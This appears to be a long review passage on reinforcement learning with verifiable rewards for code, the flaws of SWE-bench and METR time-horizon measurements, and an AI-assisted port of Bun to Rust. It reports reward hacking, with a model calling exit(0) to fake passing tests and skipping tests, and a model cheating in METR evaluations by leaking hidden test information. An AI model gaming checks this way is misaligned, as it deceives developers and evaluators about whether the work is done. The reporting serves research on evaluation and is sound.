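Limits on answer length can also create or hide a crossing. Models often write longer answers before RLVR than after it, and an answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong. In one comparison with a limit of about 8,000 tokens, the original model ran out of tokens on 31% of its attempts and the trained model on 12%. Part of the trained model's lead at one attempt therefore came from its shorter answers fitting within the limit. Yang repeated the comparison on 1,060 new math competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The table gives the trained model's lead in percentage points.

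| Trained model | Lead at 1 attempt | Lead at 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The losses for the two smaller models pass Yang's test, and the larger models show no clear loss. Model size or the developers' training methods may explain the difference. On 542 programming problems, the two smaller models did better than their starting model with one attempt and never clearly fell behind it. When Yang cut the token limit to about 2,000, both did worse than the starting model at every number of attempts k up to 64. The evidence for the published crossings is therefore weaker on code than on mathematics.

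The real losses are concentrated in a few problems. The model that ProRL started from solved two competition problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other never. The trained models stopped solving only 2% to 3% of the problems that the original models could solve, and they usually repeated the same wrong answer to those problems. Most of the other hard problems became easier. This supports part of the claim by Yue and colleagues, since training did remove some solutions, but it doesn't fit the idea that RLVR generally makes models worse at hard problems and better at easy ones.

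### Longer training and combined skills

NVIDIA developed ProRL in response to Yue and colleagues, arguing that earlier training runs had been too short and that prolonged reinforcement learning could extend what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL's clearest gains were on puzzles about two-dimensional letter shapes, where the original model did poorly. Yang's test shows that the ProRL model lost a little coverage in competition mathematics. The difference probably arose because the original model had seen plenty of competition mathematics and few such puzzles, so training had more to add on the puzzles.

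Another reply tests whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of functions that transform strings, for example by reversing or repeating them. The functions had uninformative names such as `func_16`. A blog post about the work, also called *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reproduces the questions, which are output prediction on code. In one, the model has to state what this program returns for "tiheass", without seeing the functions' definitions:

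`def main_solution(x): return func_2(func_16(x), 3)`

Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to combine them. When the training also included problems that nest one function inside another, the model learned to solve these and could handle deeper nesting than it had practised. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to the same problems did not have this effect. The skill carried over to a number puzzle, as long as the model had already learned the puzzle's basic steps.

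This experiment also suggests why benchmark averages can mislead. On problems with one function, and to a lesser extent two, the original model caught up as k grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On problems with three or more, it stayed well behind even at large k. A benchmark made up mostly of problems that the original model can occasionally solve would show only that it catches up.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Select and Improve*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They invented an arithmetic of eleven numbers with unfamiliar names. In some problems, the model was given a number and a series of steps and had to find the result. In others, it was given the result and had to find the starting number. Working forwards suits the first kind of problem, and working backwards suits the second. They fine-tuned the model on short problems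 with solutions that used one method or both, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps.

Reinforcement learning barely improved a model that had seen only forward solutions, from 57% to 58%, and no model invented the method it had not been shown. A model that had seen both methods rose from 47% to 96%, mainly because it learned which method to use for which problem. Reinforcement learning also made a known method more reliable. The model that only worked backwards went from 39% to 96% on problems that require finding the starting number, but only when the practice problems were longer than those in fine-tuning.

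The same study also tested multi-part problems, in which each answer feeds into the next part. When fine-tuning had included two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the parts separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues say that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. The difference may be that Yuan's model practised on pairs of functions, which it could presumably sometimes get right, whereas this one had to start with at least three parts. If all its attempts in a group failed, GRPO would have given it no training signal.

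*Composition-RL* (2026) supports starting with pairs. It joins ordinary training problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after training on the single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. Both versions of each model had reinforcement learning, so the result shows that the choice of problems matters, but not what the models could have solved before reinforcement learning if given many attempts.

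Better selection is also hard to distinguish from new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long solution falls exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it will complete about one attempt in 27,000, and its pass@256 will be about 1%. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it will succeed in 12% of attempts. The model can then solve a problem that was practically out of reach, even though training taught it no new kind of step.

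### Problems that start at zero

The hardest test is a problem that the model never solves, where ordinary GRPO gives no training signal. Sun and colleagues built such problems from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a small programming language to describe the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. One family of problems requires a factory that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3 4B solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each.

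Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement, as expected. The researchers then rewarded the share of tests that each program passed. A program that passed six tests out of ten scored better than one that passed three, so rewards could differ even within a group of failed programs. Performance improved at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with hardly any programs fully correct. The researchers then switched back to the pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 more steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems. Then its success rate rose abruptly, and it ended up solving all the test problems.

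For code, this is the best evidence that reinforcement learning can take a model well beyond its earlier abilities. It doesn't show that training created the skill from nothing. A model that succeeds once in 5,000 attempts, for example, could still fail 12,800 times in a row, and the sudden rise probably began when the model happened to produce a few complete solutions and training reinforced them. Still, the trained model would have given a programmer a working program nearly every time, while the original would have given none.

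On a harder family of Manufactoria problems, partial credit slightly raised the share of tests passed, but the model never produced a correct program. Training first on easier problems about matching colour patterns prepared the model for the target family without partial credit, but training on problems of similar difficulty that treated the colours as binary numbers did not. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also proposes a graded sequence of problems, because standard RLVR has nothing to reinforce on the problems that most need a new approach.

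Sun and colleagues also trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. The training problems covered moving containers and gravity separately. After training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined such features, compared with almost none before. It still failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as those where a ball repeats the same path forever.

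Other recent studies are harder to interpret. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the math problems that a model had failed in all 256 attempts. It found that the model solved some of them during training but stopped solving some problems it had solved before. Some of the gains could be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% on a problem has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts and a 23% chance of solving it at least once in the next 256, even without any training.

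*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports both outcomes from one model in competitive programming. Training the model to judge solutions raised its success rate on a single attempt from about 20% to 26% but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. Further training on writing solutions did widen that range. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved about 73%, still substantially more than the fine-tuned model it started from. The study suggests that programming offers more varied solutions than mathematics and a more informative reward. But Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in both subjects, so the subject alone can't explain the difference. The amount of training and the choice of problems probably matter more.

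On this evidence, RLVR as developers commonly used it up to 2025 mostly made models more reliable at what they could already do occasionally, and slightly reduced their coverage. It can do more when training includes problems just beyond the model's reach and rewards partial progress. Experiments on purpose-built tasks show this more clearly than ordinary programming benchmarks do.

### Copying a stronger model

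A model can also learn through distillation, in which developers fine-tune it to predict, token by token, the chains of thought and answers that a stronger model has written. People often group distillation with reinforcement learning because both produce models that reason at length. But a distilled model doesn't have to find the solutions itself, so it can learn from ones it would never have produced, including for problems where GRPO would give no signal.

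Yue and colleagues compared distillation with RLVR on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than the original at every k, whereas the version trained with RLVR fell behind the original at large k. They see this as a fundamental difference between the methods. The difference is real for the model being trained, but DeepSeek-R1 developed its own reasoning largely through reinforcement learning. Distillation can pass on what a larger model gained that way, so its success is not evidence that reinforcement learning adds nothing new.

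Experiments that fine-tune on written solutions support the same conclusion. Yang trained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with either GRPO or fine-tuning and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. All four GRPO versions fell behind the original model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the fine-tuned version remained ahead of it throughout. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, *LUMOS* (2026) found that fine-tuning and RLVR did about equally well at one attempt, and that fine-tuning's advantage grew with the number of attempts.

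Fine-tuning can also account for most of a model's progress. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), three rounds of fine-tuning raised the score of a model called Nano-CC from 21.7% to 46.7% on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 48.5%. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning reached only 24.9% after 30 steps. The reinforcement learning runs were short, and long solutions meant they took a lot of compute, so more training might have raised the scores further.

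Reinforcement learning had the advantage when models had to practise running code. Yuan found this with string functions, and *Programming by Backprop* found it with programs that a model had already read. After Maimon and colleagues trained CWM to predict program outputs, it also did better with one attempt than it had with ten before.

### Repairs in real projects

Contest problems fit in one file and come with tests, but to apply reinforcement learning to large software projects, developers need tasks that a computer can set up and check automatically. *SWE-RL* (2025), from Meta, avoided much of the work of building such tasks by using the history of public projects, including the faults people reported and the changes that fixed them. A simple rule scored the model's proposed change by its similarity to the programmers' actual change. The system didn't have to run any code, but a correct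 repair that looked different from the programmers' could score badly. In this respect, the reward was closer to next-token loss than to a test suite.

The resulting 70-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on tasks outside its training, while a version fine-tuned on the same kind of work got worse at them. So even a reward based on the text of a repair can improve a model's performance on other tasks, perhaps because the model has to work out its own reasoning before answering.

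Later systems run the code. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DeepSWE, an open model rewarded only for verified solutions, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, which trained in 20,000 simulated computers at once. In these systems, as in CWM's reinforcement learning, the model acts as an agent, often over many turns, and a single reward at the end applies to all of its actions.

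The companies behind the leading models disclose much less about reinforcement learning than about their scores. The survey reports only that OpenAI and Anthropic have emphasised reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on people's preferences for Codex and Claude Code. Alibaba's Qwen team gives more detail in *SWE-Universe* (2026). It built a large number of test environments from real projects and used the result of each project's test script as the reward. Before training, it had the model try the tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard, because attempts at them would mostly have all succeeded or all failed, giving no training signal. A 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests code repair in several programming languages, rose from about 32% to a peak of 42%. The team also used the method on its flagship, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which scored 75.3%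 on SWE-bench Verified, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from reinforcement learning.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning more cleanly in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. They took Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters that was already good at agentic coding, and trained it further with reinforcement learning alone, in a single pass through 1,700 tasks. Its single-attempt scores rose on all six benchmarks they tried, for example from 60.1% to 64.8% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 67.4% to 82.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line.

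After training, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4 rose from 0.0% to 7.6%. This isn't necessarily a new ability, because a model that scores zero with one attempt per task might still solve some tasks if given a hundred attempts. Most of the original model's failures on another benchmark were near misses, and the trained model often needed about a quarter to a third fewer steps. Both findings suggest that training mainly made existing skills more dependable. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so they have an interest in showing that a small set of expert-made tasks is enough.

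### Programs that pass without being correct

The reward in RLVR depends on the tests, and tests cover only some of the inputs a program could receive. Suppose a function should sort a list and the only test is whether it turns [3, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 3]. A program that reverses the list passes, and GRPO then makes that program more likely, as it would a correct one. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns rewards without doing what its developers intended.

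*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) documents a clear case of a model learning to exploit unit tests while being trained on programming tasks. A bug in the training system allowed a program to exit with the code that normally signals success before all the tests had run. The model learned to do this by calling `exit(0)`, and received the reward without a working solution. It also learned to raise an error that makes the testing software skip a test. Both exploits require some knowledge of execution, but learning how code affects the test system doesn't help a user who wants a working program.

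Developers try to close such gaps before training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) removed programming problems whose tests did not cover unusual inputs well enough, because rewarding wrong programs is known to harm training. Mehta and colleagues hid the tests from the model and gave partial credit for the checks it passed, but cut the reward to zero if it broke anything that had worked before. The zero reward stops a model from fixing one function by breaking another, as long as a test covers the other function.

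Weak tests also affect the dispute over whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. The argument that nobody can guess a correct program holds only if the tests catch wrong ones. A model given a hundred attempts is more likely to find a wrong program that passes, so pass@k at large k can overstate what either model can do. This is one reason researchers use HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests to two older benchmarks. Cheating is also a problem for METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete.

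## Measuring automated software engineering

Most software engineering benchmarks score a model's work by running tests, as RLVR does in training, so gaps in the tests can distort benchmark scores as well as training rewards. Two widely cited measures are SWE-bench, which counts how many reported bugs a model can fix, and METR's time horizon, which estimates the length of the tasks it can complete. Scores on both have risen steeply since 2023, and by 2026 the strongest models were so close to the top of both scales that further gains were hard to interpret.

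### How a reported fault becomes a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) built 2,294 tasks from GitHub issues and pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. Each issue is a user's short report of a fault, and the matching pull request changes the code in response and adds tests for the change. The model receives the issue and the project's repository (all its files) as it stood before the repair, and has to edit the code to fix the fault.

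One reported issue was that Django, a tool for building websites, accepted usernames ending in a line break. Django checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python matches both at the end of a text and just before a final line break. The programmers fixed this by replacing `$` with `\Z`, which matches only at the very end.

The model's repair is then run against tests that the model cannot see, and it counts only if it passes all of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the fault is fixed. For the username fault, such a test might submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django rejects it. The second set passes both before and after a correct repair, so it detects damage to the rest of the project.

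Claude 2, the best model in the original study, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Some tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or the tests rejected correct repairs. OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026, the best score on this set was 80.9%. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, but removing unfair tasks can't explain most of such a large rise.

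### Faulty tests and remembered repairs

Progress then slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

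The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail missing from the issue. In one task, the model has to make a tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer happened to choose. A correct repair that uses any other name fails before the tests run.

In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the task did not describe. For example, one pull request to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three faults in the same function, but the task described only the last one. Models often fixed that fault correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

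The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also found evidence of contamination, meaning that a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that Django had added a setting of that name around version 4.1, then decided to include it.

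OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, and used another model to check that GPT-5 had not given away the answers. Each of the three could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for the username fault when GPT-5 had given it only the task's ID. The probe shows that the models had seen some of the material, but it does not measure how many points this added to their scores.

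Contamination raises scores and overly strict tests lower them, but these errors don't simply cancel out. When a test requires a function name that the task doesn't give, a model can only guess the name unless it remembers the original repair. Strict tests therefore reward memory, and models with high scores may have few other points left to gain. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

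In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of these tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents then examined those tasks, and a researcher who checked their reports judged 200 to be broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each task, and this group judged 249 to be broken.

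This audit also found tests that accepted incomplete repairs. The engineers considered this the main flaw in 9.4% of all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the review with AI agents.

Lenient tests only partly explain how a model could score 80.3% when so many tasks were broken. The engineers judged 66% of the tasks sound, and a model that solved all of those and passed every task with lenient tests would have scored only about 75%. The best model must therefore have passed at least 36 tasks that the engineers considered broken in other ways. It may have guessed or memorized the unstated requirements, or the engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. OpenAI did find contamination on SWE-bench Pro, but it was rarer and less serious, and no model could reproduce a complete repair.

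The benchmark faults matter less when researchers compare versions of one model on the same tasks, as in Meta's ablation of CWM, because most of the faults affect every version alike. They matter more for claims about what share of real bugs a model can fix. Scores on benchmarks still in use also vary widely, as Kimi K2.7 Code's results on two versions of Terminal-Bench showed.

### Repairs that maintainers would reject

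In a real project, even if a repair passes the tests, a maintainer (one of the people responsible for the project) still has to read it and decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how often maintainers would merge repairs that SWE-bench Verified counts as correct.

Four active maintainers reviewed 296 repairs written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The repairs covered 95 issues in scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair. METR asked them to review the code as they normally would but not to expect new tests, because nobody had asked the models to write any.

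Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 repairs that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR divided the models' merge rates by this baseline, so a model would have an adjusted score of 50% if maintainers accepted its repairs for 34% of issues.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

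With only 47 human repairs, chance could easily move the baseline by 13 points either way. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But even if the true baseline were 55%, the gap would still be about 17 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact baseline.

Some rejected repairs did not fix the fault or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its rejected repairs failed only on code quality. GPT-5 was considerably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models.

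A model's knowledge of what code does mainly affects whether the repair works. Better instructions might prevent many of the complaints about style, and METR says that its results do not show a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, while a human programmer would normally read the maintainer's comments and revise the change. The human-written repairs for these issues were small, averaging about 17 changed lines, and all five models date from 2024 and 2025.

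METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests. When it checked this with 31 failed repairs covering 27 issues, a maintainer would have merged a repair for only one issue. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests reject correct work, because OpenAI examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests should be most common. The older models in METR's study failed many more tasks, probably because their repairs were wrong.

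### Measuring tasks by human working time

A percentage on SWE-bench is hard to compare with anything outside the benchmark. METR's time horizon instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. The model usually finishes much faster, so the horizon is not how long it can work alone.

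The current version, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times most of them by paying professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the models.

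METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. If nobody attempts or completes a task, a researcher estimates its length.

Each model attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results, which METR (2026) sets out in a note from March. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is

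probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the value of *t* at which the probability of success is one half, and β determines how steeply that probability falls as tasks get longer. The fitted *h* and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable, with less weight on each task that has many similar ones in the suite.

The same curve becomes a straight line if we use logarithms:

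log(chance of success / chance of failure) = β × (log *h* − log *t*)

Suppose a model passes 70% of one-hour tasks and 30% of 16-hour tasks. Using natural logarithms, the left side is then +0.85 for the shorter tasks and −0.85 for the longer ones. The line crosses zero halfway between them, which on a logarithmic scale is at four hours. The 50% horizon is therefore four hours, even though the model attempted no four-hour task. The slope gives β = 1.69 / log 16, or about 0.61.

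To find the 80% horizon, we look for the task length at which the model succeeds four times as often as it fails:

80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

In the example, this is about 25 minutes, roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon. The gap is similar for real models. In METR's March analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of just over one hour.

A 50% horizon can also hide large differences between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in the first version of the suite. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Whether such a model succeeds on a two-hour task therefore depends mostly on which kind of task it is, and trying again often won't help.

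### From minutes to hours

METR (2026) published these estimates in January. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon, minutes | Range, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 101 | 58–170 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days counting only models since 2023, and every 89 days counting only those since 2024. The last figure was 109 days with the earlier suite of 170 tasks. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered those of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57%, so the apparent speed of progress depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

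The measured horizons also depend on the people METR times. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the human sample as very small and biased, and the tasks as contrived. If the professionals in the sample took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would be twice what it should be. The doubling time would stay the same, because the ratios between horizons wouldn't change. The bias would distort the trend only if it differed between short and long tasks. That is hard to rule out, because METR has human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relies on estimates for the rest.

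In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalized large values of β and so made all the curves too shallow. Most of the evidence for a strong model comes from tasks shorter than its horizon, so a curve that is too shallow falls to 50% at too long a task length. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The March note also shows that failures on easy tasks can raise a model's 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. When METR counted all its attempts at these tasks as successes, the fitted curve became steeper. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves also tends to lower the 50% horizons of recent models and raise their 80% horizons.

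A few tasks can change the estimated horizon as much as the choice of curve does. When METR left out the tasks that it had published, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, which is evidence against contamination. Almost all of the difference came from five public AI research tasks that reward optimising a program, and Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at such work in general.

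The human times are also rough. METR estimates that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the length of several of the tasks listed as longest, which would inflate the strongest models' horizons. Its best guess is that correcting for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

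These problems get worse as models near the end of the scale. In its February progress report, METR (2026) called the suite nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

To see why, suppose another model has the same slope as the model in the invented example but passes 70% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks. Its horizon would be 64 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite. If it passed 80%, its horizon would be about 155 hours, so a difference of ten percentage points on a handful of tasks would more than double the result.

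### When a model cheats

Cheating is another difficulty in measuring automated software engineering. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using its standard agent software. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids, which resembles the reward hacking that researchers see in training. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

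The horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon, hours | 95% interval, hours |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Leave out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure useful work. But this could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solutions it did not produce. Excluding these attempts avoids both problems, but it removed all the data for several long tasks, and those tasks most affect the estimate when the horizon is this long.

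METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. That judgement is plausible, but it no longer rests mainly on the time horizon. METR also suspects that the wording of its prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. If so, two models of equal ability could get very different horizons because one cheats more often.

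### Longer tasks and questions of judgement

METR published a new version of the measurement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present it in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as part of a broader update on tasks relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

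*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures fit the earlier trend fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added in February, had a horizon of 12 hours, and GPT-6 Astra came out about seven months later. An increase from 12 to 40 hours in that time would mean a doubling about every four months. The comparison is rough because the two models were tested on different sets of tasks.

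Models did much worse when the work required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that models' shortcomings on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

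Some of this gap may reflect the reviewers' high standards. Maintainers of SWE-bench projects rejected almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had merged. But models that can finish a week's worth of programming completely failed to design a useful evaluation, which suggests that success on long tasks with a checkable result is a poor guide to performance on work without one.

### What automatic grading leaves out

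A task that a computer can grade needs a clear goal, a fixed starting point and a result that a program can check. Much software work has none of these. A customer may not know what they want, the right design may depend on a conversation from last year, and a poor choice may cause trouble only when somebody tries to extend the program.

METR's tasks also favour people and models that start with no background knowledge. METR compares a two-hour task in its suite to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer. An engineer who already knows the project might do the equivalent job in much less time. So a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do that engineer's work for an eight-hour day, even if the work is all programming.

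Horizons for other kinds of work can be very different. In a January note on the measure's limitations, one of its main developers at METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to use a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. He also notes that OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs. This is puzzling because price should roughly track the hours a job takes.

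Selecting gradable tasks can also exaggerate the rate of progress. Developers can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task with an automatic check, so models get the most practice on the kind of work that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that progress on several measures of capability sped up in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, but cautions that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose results are harder to verify. METR similarly warned that the index behind its November study of progress at Anthropic measures easily verified tasks and might overstate the real improvement, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

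Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that extrapolations from METR's chart greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that models can complete. He attributes part of the error to this selection of clear-cut tasks. His criticism is strongest against people who read the chart as a forecast for all work. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that agents did worse on messier tasks in its original study, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result.

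A company can't necessarily hand over its eight-hour tasks to a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours, because someone has to find and repair the failures. METR's January note suggests that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially when mistakes are serious and hard to notice.

Nobody can yet measure a 99% horizon. Estimating one would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, and almost none of them could be faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of bad tests, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken.

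## How much software work AI now does in practice

In May 2026, AI agents translated more than half a million lines of working software from one programming language to another in 11 days. Sumner (2026) estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year. Studies of ordinary programming find much smaller gains, even at companies where AI now writes most of the code. Much of the difference comes from what share of a job is writing code and how much of the other work is already done.

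### Porting Bun to a new language

Bun is a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in the language Zig, and Anthropic bought the project in December 2025. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. His account is detailed, but he now works for Anthropic and has an interest in the result.

Bun's developers repeatedly had to fix crashes and memory leaks. In Zig, programmers write instructions to release each block of memory after the program finishes using it. If they forget one of these instructions, the program uses more and more memory, and if they release a block too early, the program may crash. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it.

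The agents got most of what they needed to know from the old program, whose 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, already specified what the new program should do. Sumner asked for a literal translation with the same structure, which left few design decisions. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they worked on the new version too. The tests made about 1.39 million checks on Linux.

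He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and other agents checked their answers. He read the results, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows did the rest of the work, each running a loop that assigned tasks to agents. For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth fixed them. Up to 64 agents worked at once. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first agent's reasoning, so they were less likely to share its assumptions.

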